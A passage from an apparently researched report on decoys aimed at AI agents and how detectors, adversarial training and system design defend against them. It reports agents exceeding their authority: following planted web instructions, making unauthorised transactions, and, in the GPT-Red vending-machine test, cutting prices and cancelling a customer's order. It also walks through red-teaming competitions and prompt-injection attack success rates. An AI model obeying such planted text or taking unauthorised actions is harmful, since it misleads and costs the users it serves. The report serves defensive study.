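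The audit also leaves the cause uncertain. People were making fake shops to fool other people long before chatbots existed, and a chatbot that searches the web may find the same shops. To learn whether AI makes the problem worse, someone would have to ask an ordinary search engine the same questions and compare the results. They would also need evidence from the sites, such as text that only an agent would read, to learn whether scammers are targeting AI.

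Britain's consumer-protection body, National Trading Standards, makes a stronger claim about the cause. It claims in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* that criminals are corrupting language models to make them recommend copies of real shops. Its evidence comes from Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, which found chatbots recommending cloned sites that take payment for goods that never arrive.

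The body supports its explanation with research showing that a small number of malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden weakness. That research shows what an attacker might be able to do, but it doesn't establish what happened with these shops. A chatbot could recommend a cloned shop because the shop appeared in its search results, even if nobody had tampered with its training data. The cause matters because developers can block a bad search result immediately but may have to retrain a model to remove something it has learned.

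### Pages planted by journalists and marketers

Journalists and marketers have planted false pages and, because they know exactly what they invented, can trace its effects on a system's answers. In December 2024, The Guardian (2024) tested ChatGPT's search tool on pages with hidden text and found that the text could alter the tool's summaries. Some of the text gave instructions, and some praised a product at length. Developers have changed these systems since then, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

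Landymore describes how a BBC journalist later used a page that anyone could read to get ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, a claim he had made up. OpenAI told the BBC that it works to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools and warns users that the tools can make mistakes. Nobody else had written about the journalist's hot-dog eating, so ChatGPT had no conflicting source, which limits what the example proves. A false claim about a well-known kettle would have to compete with hundreds of genuine reviews.

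ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports a similar test by Fractl, a digital marketing agency. AI models recommended a company Fractl had invented in up to 100% of test runs. That is the highest rate, and an average would be more informative. In the same test, about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice. A business owner who asks once and sees a competitor's name therefore has little evidence of manipulation.

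AI systems can give false answers about an invented brand even when no one has planted a lie about it. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which the marketing-software company created a fictional brand called Xarumei. Some of the test's 56 questions assumed events that had never happened, such as a defective product or a sudden rise in sales.

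In the first phase, Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused the brand Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Copilot handled neutral questions adequately but often accepted the premise of leading ones. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Gemini often refused to treat Xarumei as real because it could not find the brand elsewhere.

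No decoy caused Perplexity's confusion with Xiaomi, so the first phase provides something like the baseline that many informal tests lack. It also shows that a product can look safe for an unhelpful reason, since Gemini's caution protects users from invented brands but could also hurt an honest company that has just opened.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case of seeded web content (pages published so that search and retrieval systems will pick them up) is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their intended audience is AI.

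In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing AI systems.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They argue that chatbots use these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on the question, a situation known as a data void, rather than because they have learned to favor the network.

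The choice of questions explains much of the difference. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. That is a reasonable way to test for a weakness, but it produces a much higher rate than ordinary questions would. The lower figures are better evidence of what a typical user sees, though four chatbots and a limited set of questions are too small a sample to be conclusive. Both tests are well over a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models.

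The two explanations may both be true. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots with little effort could publish on subjects that reliable sources ignore. Luo and Chen's experiment with invented brands fits this, since models were much easier to fool about restaurants than about phones, where they already knew the main brands. Even if a data void explains why the network's pages reach chatbots' answers, its owners may still have intended to influence chatbots.

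The explanations call for different remedies. If chatbots give too much weight to the network's sites, developers can block or downgrade those sites. If the main problem is a shortage of other sources, blocking them would help less, because another obscure site with the same claim could take their place. A better test would compare false claims that the network has repeated equally often but reliable outlets have covered to different degrees. If chatbots repeated only the claims with little other coverage, that would support the data-void explanation.

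### Linking a decoy to a loss

Very few of these measurements trace a decoy to someone who lost money or a job. *I used ChatGPT to shop online* (Caswell, 2026) is a rare first-hand account by a technology writer who used ChatGPT to shop for a bathing suit and was scammed. This one case shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is or whether the shop had done anything to attract ChatGPT in particular.

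The closest thing to a measure of exposure is data from Ask Silver, which show cloned shops receiving hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, according to National Trading Standards. These visits don't measure losses, because a visitor may notice the odd web address and leave, or pay and later get a refund from the card company. Banks already know how much each customer lost, so they could help link losses to AI recommendations by asking customers who report a fake shop how they found it.

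An employer could measure the effect of hidden text in résumés without misleading anyone. It could remove the hidden text from past applications, run them through its screening software again, and compare the scores. Any difference would come from the hidden text, apart from random variation, which repeated runs would reveal. The employer could then check whether the applicants who gained had moved ahead of someone with a better visible résumé. Zhang and colleagues did not have the hiring decisions for the applications in which they found hidden text. Employers have such decisions, but may never have looked for hidden text.

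## Tests of detection

An employer looking for hidden text, an exchange looking for spoof orders, or a developer trying to keep injected pages away from an agent would need a detector. Most detectors score each item and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold can catch more decoys but also cause more false alarms. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of innocent items that the detector flags.

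Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide both. In a project at Stevens Institute of Technology, Koduru trained a program to spot spoofing in a simulated market. The program was about 99% accurate but found almost none of the spoofing, because spoofing was so rare that "normal" was nearly always the right answer.

### Market surveillance

Surveillance software looks for the sequence in Coscia's trading: a large order on one side of the book, a trade on the other side, then a quick cancellation. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, turned the facts of court cases, including Coscia's, into six conditions. They applied them to full order data for 127 Canadian shares from May 2010 to July 2011. The data gave each trader a masked identifier, so the researchers could connect orders on opposite sides of the book. To count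 as spoofing, an order had to:

- end in cancellation
- beat the best price on its own side when the trader placed it
- follow within one second of the same trader's order on the other side
- be larger than that other order
- disappear within one second after the other order traded or was cancelled
- come from a trader who made no trade in the same direction during that second

On an average day, an average stock had 128 orders that met all six conditions. For five of them, the order on the other side traded.

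No list of the true spoofers exists for this market, so the method's error rate is unknown. An indirect check compares Canadian shares that were also listed in the US with shares listed only in Canada. In the five days after the SEC announced a manipulation case, the number of flagged orders fell in the first group relative to the second. This would be expected if many of the flagged traders knew they were breaking American law, although nervous market makers might also have cut back.

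Brogaard and colleagues made the conditions strict to avoid flagging market makers, and they acknowledge that this undercounts spoofing. Sarao's orders would fail the second condition because he kept them a few steps away from the best price. Mingran Wang placed fake orders through one brokerage and traded through another, so the software would also miss him if his two accounts had different identifiers.

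Other researchers create the ground truth themselves. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel, spreading the fake orders over several price levels. Their best detector found 95% of the spoofing with a precision of 40%, so three of every five alerts were false. The same model with ordinary training found 73% with a precision of 24%. This design is limited because the other traders in a recording can't react to the inserted orders, which is why Byrd used a simulated market instead.

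Enforcement records avoid that problem but are scarce. Byrd mentions earlier work that used data from Chinese regulators to identify days when spoofing occurred. Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, used an Indian regulator's order that lists the dates on which a firm allegedly pushed a bank-share index up or down to profit on options. They fixed their detector's thresholds using 2023 data and tested it on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which were on the regulator's list. The detector flagged 41 days, including all ten, whereas flagging 41 days at random would have found about two.

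If there was no manipulation on the unlisted days, only 24% of the alerts were correct. Some of the other 31 days may have involved manipulation that the regulator didn't list, and Chen and Hybinette support this by showing that the same features drove both groups of alerts. I would expect that whether or not those days involved manipulation, since the detector had only three inputs and flagged all 41 days for unusual values of them. The result also may not apply to spoofing, since Byrd cites an earlier system that could detect a classic pump-and-dump but not spoofing.

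False alarms do the most harm to firms whose honest trading resembles spoofing. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, for example, the trained detector sometimes flagged the large market maker.

### Hidden-text checks

A hidden-text check compares the text that software extracts from a file with an image of the page as a person would see it. The comparison detector in Zhang and colleagues' résumé study worked this way. Simple rules that look for known tricks, such as white type, take fewer resources but miss any trick that isn't on the list. For instance, the custom font that Li, Xiong and colleagues used on AI paper reviewers has an ordinary size and colour, but a comparison would expose it because the words on the page differ from the words in the file.

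Simple rules can still do better in practice. The hand checks in the résumé study imply that the detector that began with simple rules found about 94% of the altered files found by either detector, while the comparison detector found about 77%. Both figures would be lower if both detectors missed some altered files.

Neither method can detect a lie written in visible text. If an applicant lists an invented degree in ordinary black type, the degree appears in both versions of the document, so comparing them shows no difference. Fake reviews and visible instructions also go undetected, and a few altered files got past ResumeShield because their instructions were visible.

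### Prompt-injection classifiers

A prompt-injection classifier is usually a small model that reads each page or document before the agent does and estimates whether it contains instructions aimed at an AI. Developers can also use a general-purpose model for this. Published scores for both vary so much that a single score is almost useless.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* found that ProtectAI v2, a free classifier, was 93.6% accurate in a November 2026 test on a mixed set of prompts. But *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that it caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are the ones in material an AI reads rather than in the user's message. A classifier from the company deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks in *When Benchmarks Lie* but also flagged 82% of the clean inputs. In the November test, it flagged 332 of 418 clean prompts.

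*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) best explains the disagreement. Liu tested fifteen classifiers on the text that agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries, bank records and product data. To get text that was certainly clean, Liu replayed the correct steps of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any model or attacker. Liu then added instructions in places where an outsider could plausibly write. In τ-bench's online shop, that was the product name, which a marketplace seller controls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code.

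The table shows the share of injections that five of the classifiers caught when Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of clean items.

| Classifier | AgentDojo | Product names in τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

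PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which accounts for its 95% score. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu put in product names, but only as short, separate prompts. This didn't help, as PIGuard caught 52% of those attacks and 56% of the others. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the three tests. A classifier seems to work on text laid out like its training examples, whether or not they included the particular attack.

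False alarms also add up over a task. If a classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean items and an agent reads $n$ of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

ProtectAI v2, at its default setting, flagged 30% of the clean AgentDojo items. The tasks averaged 3.5 items each, so if errors are independent, a false alarm would be expected in 71% of tasks. Liu measured 69%. On the same assumption, a false-alarm rate of 1% per page would interrupt about a third of the tasks of a search agent that reads 40 pages per task. PIGuard flagged a harmless message confirming a password change and gave it the highest possible score.

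Real web pages are a harder test because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as buttons and help text. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy, added some injections from an older benchmark, and paired each altered page with a clean copy. They kept only injections that were visible in a screenshot, so a check for hidden text would find none of them.

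The table covers the pages in HTML, the code a browser reads. The catch rates follow from the reported accuracy, since half the test pages were clean.

| Detector | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

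BrowseSafe-Guard is a tiny model that the researchers trained on other pages from the same collection. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, against $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But Liu's results suggest it would score lower on pages from elsewhere, and even here its false-alarm rate rose to 6–7% when it read the same pages in two other text formats. Some injections try to override a user's preferences, which would clearly be useful to a dishonest seller. Detection rates for these injections fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points when the researchers converted pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, even though the full text was still there.

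A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same page when Chen and colleagues asked it only to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. Another model judged whether the agent had "followed" the injection, by a loose standard. When the researchers checked whether the attacker's goal had been met, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2% of tasks. The gap between recognising injections and resisting them is still a good argument for running the check as a separate step before the agent starts work.

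*LongPIBench* (2026), the most relevant source of figures for hiring, tested nine detectors on synthetic résumés with one type of attack. Two flagged nothing, two flagged everything and a fifth flagged 99% of the clean résumés. Prompt Guard had no false alarms but missed 42% of the injections. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, missed none but flagged 41% of the clean résumés, although it had flagged almost no clean inputs in Liu's tests. An employer would therefore learn very little from Liu's scores about how the same detector would classify its applicants' résumés.

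General models used as judges are also sensitive to the wording of the request. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, four wordings produced catch rates from 11% to 93%, with false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 19%. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared a judge with three dedicated detectors on a mixture of attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks, and the paper concludes that none was fit to block content automatically. One of them, Jev, missed 65% of the attacks at its default setting, while a version of Jev caught about 92% of the injected pages in BrowseSafe++.

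Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change the decoy to get past it, have beaten many published detectors. Catch rates measured on fixed attacks are therefore upper limits on the rates against adaptive ones.

### Fake reviews written by AI

A review site can judge whether a review is genuine by its text, the history of the account that posted it, or purchase records. AI has made the text much less reliable evidence. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

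Language models did no better than people at spotting fake reviews, but they made different mistakes. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of fake negative ones. The models tended to accept most reviews as real, which is the worse fault in a shopping agent. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites similar results for other kinds of writing. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50–52% of the time, and in another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But people who use language models for writing every day could identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. AI writing evidently has recognizable signs, though a two-sentence product review has room for fewer of them.

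Trained classifiers have done much better in published tests. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025) describes one that was 95.4% accurate on 3,286 reviews. It caught 95% of the computer-written reviews and wrongly flagged 90 of the 2,063 real ones, or 4.4%. Review sites almost never know which model wrote a review, and Meng and colleagues point to research suggesting that such classifiers may fail without that information.

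Even a perfect detector of AI writing would also be an unreliable test for fake reviews. It would flag any honest reviews that customers had tidied up with a chatbot and miss any fake ones that sellers had paid people to write. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that defined a fake review as one that doesn't reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead. The study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were probably fake.

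Account history and purchase records can help detect fake reviews even when the text is convincing. A burst of five-star ratings from new accounts is suspicious, and a purchase record is evidence that the reviewer at least bought the product. Sellers can get around purchase checks by refunding people who buy the product and praise it, but that costs more than generating text. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. They tested only text, so their results support using other evidence but don't show how well purchase checks work. The platform would have to check the records, since a shopping agent normally sees the reviews but not the records.

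### An illustration with 10,000 résumés

The following numbers are illustrative. An employer receives 10,000 résumés, and 1% of them, or 100, carry hidden text. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 clean files. The share of flags that are correct is:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 9{,}900} = \frac{95}{95 + 198} \approx 32\%$$

The detector flags 293 résumés, but 198 of them, about two-thirds, contain no hidden text. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged applicant would turn away those 198 people along with the 95 who had hidden text.

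Some of the 95 may not have cheated, because they may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The same file will probably trigger the same detector every time, so an applicant with such a template could be rejected by every employer that uses that detector and never find out why.

Catching more of the hidden text would barely help. Even if a detector caught all 100 altered files, only 34% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 83%. The cheaper detector in the hireEZ study seems to have had a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, wrongly flagging roughly 110 of 62,029 files. About one in seven of its flags was still wrong, which is too many for a decision that nobody reviews.

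The employer can delete the hidden text and score what remains instead of rejecting the applicant. This removes any advantage from the trick and does not harm honest applicants. Alternatively, a recruiter can review the 293 files, about 3% of the total. Exchanges use their alerts in a similar way, as a reason to investigate a trader rather than as proof.

The web has the same problem with false alarms, on a larger scale. BrowseSafe++ started with 1.09 million different pages that looked suspicious. A working agent's injection classifier had flagged about 603,000, before duplicates were removed, and the rest came from a search for typical phrases. Chen and colleagues had three AI models vote on every page, and only 5.3% turned out to contain a real injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, around nine in ten of its flags would have been false alarms. The company behind the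 agent may have chosen a low threshold on purpose, because a false alarm on a web page does much less harm than one on a person's job application.

### Decoys planted by defenders

Defenders can avoid much of this problem by planting their own decoys where an honest visitor has no reason to go. A company might leave a fake password in a private file. Nobody should ever try it, so one attempt is strong evidence that a person or program has been reading files without permission. A web page link that people can't see can detect automated visitors in a similar way, but following it is weaker evidence of bad intent because an ordinary search crawler may do so.

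Some site owners instead plant an instruction that asks an AI visitor to reveal itself. Khodayari and colleagues found such traps on 245 hosts. The traps work only if the model obeys, and models rarely followed the real web injections they tested. If the traps are no more effective than other injections, most AI visitors will go undetected, and a site owner who sees no response can't assume that the visitor was a person. Better training against prompt injection would make these traps even less useful, but the planted password would still work because it doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

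## Tests of robustness training and system design

Detectors are meant to block decoys before the agent reads them. Developers can also train the agent to resist decoys that get through, or design the system so that a deceived agent can do little harm. Most published tests of training and system design use prompt injection, and the results are much less informative about false evidence.

### Adversarial training

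Adversarial training means training a model on manipulated inputs, with reward for behaving as it would without the manipulation. The standard formula is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

For an agent that reads a shop's web page, the parts mean the following:

- $x$ is the user's request together with the honest page, and $y$ is the right action, such as buying the quietest kettle under $50.
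- $\delta$ is a manipulation, such as a sentence added to a review, and $S$ is the set of manipulations that the training covers.
- $f_\theta$ is the agent, and $\theta$ stands for its settings, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how far the agent's action is from $y$.

The inner $\max$ finds the manipulation in $S$ that causes the largest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over many requests and pages, and $\min$ adjusts the settings to make the average as small as possible.

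Suppose $S$ contains three planted instructions, which cause losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Training reduces the third loss until it is no longer the largest. A fake noise test that makes a loud kettle look quiet is not in $S$, so its loss never enters the formula. The agent may still learn something that helps against it, but the training doesn't require this.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum for text, because there are too many possible sentences. Developers instead use people or programs to search for damaging sentences, then train the agent against the worst manipulation they find. This is why *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests its defence with attackers trained directly on the defended model. Testing with such attackers can show whether a defence works beyond the patterns in its training data.

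A model can also improve in one setting and get worse in another. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves. A recruiter who copies a CV into a chat window may therefore have less protection than one whose agent opens the same CV on a web page.

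### Training models to ignore planted instructions

One approach trains the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in a web page or document. If a product page contains an instruction to buy the deluxe model and the user asked for the cheapest, the agent should follow the user's request. The idea dates from 2024, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a newer set of training examples for it. The ranking helps only if the model knows where each passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge this partly by how the passage sounds.

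Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same manipulated page. In one reply the agent does what the user asked, and in the other it obeys the planted text. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. Pairs are easy to produce, but a fixed collection covers only the tricks its makers thought of.

Reinforcement learning can keep producing new attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model and several defender models trained at the same time. The attacker, GPT-Red, earned a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection, while a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) similarly trains web agents against an adaptive attacker in a simulated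 web.

The reward for completing the task matters because without it an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. OpenAI states that the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default. OpenAI designed the over-refusal tests itself, so an outside test would be better evidence.

### What the labs reported in 2026

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful figures for comparing companies come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks submitted in its competitions. It covers coding, the use of software tools, and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen as a person would. The figures below estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

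| Model | July 2026 (1,130 attacks) | September 2026 (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The September figures for the two OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic published the other September figures. The companies used slightly different sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection. Those differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 1.0% and 8.5%.

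Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in September, after Gray Swan added newer attacks. A low attack success rate on this benchmark can therefore go out of date within two months. Gray Swan also shares attack data with the companies, which could use it to train later models on similar attacks.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in tool use. Computer use is the closest of the three to shopping on an ordinary website.

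OpenAI's own tests show a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of injections in outside material and Astra resisted 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that OpenAI used in training, which probably explains some of the difference.

OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's benchmark rank the three GPT-5.6 models differently. In OpenAI's tests, Sol followed prompt injections in 3.77% of cases, Terra in 3.32% and Luna in 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But on the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Luna within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, more than twice as often as against Sol.

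Anthropic also uses adaptive tests, in which an attacker refines its attacks through trial and error. The next table gives results for models with reasoning turned on. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeded. The safeguards are a program that checks incoming text for injections and, in the browser test, a second program that can block the agent's actions.

| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
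|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Claude Mythos 5 | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

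Fable 5.1 was the model most resistant to Gray Swan's fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker succeeded against it in most coding scenarios. The attacker had trained on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic points out that few real attackers would have this advantage.

Opus 5's rate in the coding test also changed, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. A stronger attacker probably doesn't explain this, because Sonnet 5's rate stayed at about 0.3%. A more likely explanation is that the September tests let a safety classifier pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which in July had failed in 7% of attempts with reasoning on and 17% with it off. The classifier may therefore have weakened protection against the attacks in this test while guarding against a different danger. Anthropic found no such effect on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Fable 5.1 and its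 substitute failed about equally often.

The browser safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. In 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier browser test, or 1.4% with safeguards. The rate for the newer Opus 4.8 was much higher, but the tests differ and developers replace tests that models have mastered, so the increase does not mean that models became less robust.

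Some outside testers report more success with attacks. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on every provider's leading models. Its tests use long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

Most of these tests count serious harms, such as stolen data, deleted files and unauthorised payments. They would not count an injection that only moves a kettle from third place to first in a ranking. Models may be worse at resisting such mild requests because the requests look harmless. The rates above therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a seller's hidden instruction is to change a recommendation.

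### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public red-teaming competition covered here, in which almost 2,000 volunteers tried to make 22 models misbehave. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When they tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, they succeeded in 36.8% of sessions by planting text in outside material and in 4.2% by writing to the agent directly. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agent that screens CVs or reads shop pages, though newer models have replaced those in the competition.

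A later competition focused on planted text. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need to know which model a shopper uses.

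About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. These similar rates don't establish that nothing had improved, because the tasks and models were different. The rates also depend partly on how participants spent their time, since they chose how often to try and which approaches to pursue.

Human attackers may also miss the worst attacks. OpenAI rebuilt the second competition's test environment and compared GPT-Red with human attackers against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and the human attackers succeeded in 13%. A model that withstands human attackers in a competition may still be vulnerable to someone with a program like GPT-Red, although OpenAI does not share GPT-Red itself.

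### One attempt and a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can become a high overall success rate if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

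Repeated attack attempts are often far from independent. In a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% of strong single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios. The average greatly understates the success rate in that one scenario and overstates it in the other 13.

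The result also depends on how the agent encounters the text. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, while an attacker who had 200 attempts in a computer-use test succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The formula's figure will be too low if an attacker studies each failure and does better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Variation between scenarios has the opposite effect, and so does a shop that closes the attacker's account after five suspicious listings.

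Shopping agents that read the same planted review don't err independently. If a hundred of them use the same model, the review may fool nearly all of them or almost none. The seller doesn't need to fool any particular shopper's agent, so the share of agents fooled matters more than the chance of fooling at least one. For example, a seller whose review leads agents to buy on 1% of 10,000 visits makes 100 sales.

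The same caution applies to a series of failed attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, a success rate above about 0.05% would be unlikely. But that estimate may not apply to a more skilled attacker, and Willison still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

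### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

According to Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation has limited effects. This is more realistic than trying to recognise every malicious input, particularly because, according to the guidance, effective attacks increasingly resemble the way con artists manipulate people.

The strictest design separates data from instructions by splitting the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and plans the steps. The other reads the web pages but cannot act on them, except to fill in requested fields, such as a kettle's price and noise level. An order on a page to buy the deluxe kettle therefore cannot reach the program that makes purchases. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich described CaMeL, a system of this kind. It completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark,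 compared with 84% for an undefended system.

The drawback would probably be greater for tasks in which the agent cannot plan until it has read the page, such as following a shop's returns procedure. A seller can also still enter a false noise level in the field, just as an applicant can still enter false information in ResumeShield's separate channel for applicants' text.

A looser design lets one model read everything but restricts what it can do afterwards. For example, the model might be allowed to compare products after reading strangers' reviews but not to change a delivery address. Such restrictions prevent little harm if they are too loose. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation and then attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, the lowest the machine allowed, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer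 it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A minimum price near each item's cost would have prevented most of the loss on sales. But tight limits also block honest actions, as the gate on orders did in Nandi and colleagues' simulated market.

Requiring the agent to ask the user before making a payment is a simpler restriction. OpenAI used realistic workplace software to test a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when it must get approval. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but did not test prompt injection. The table shows how often each model made an unauthorised transaction.

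| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
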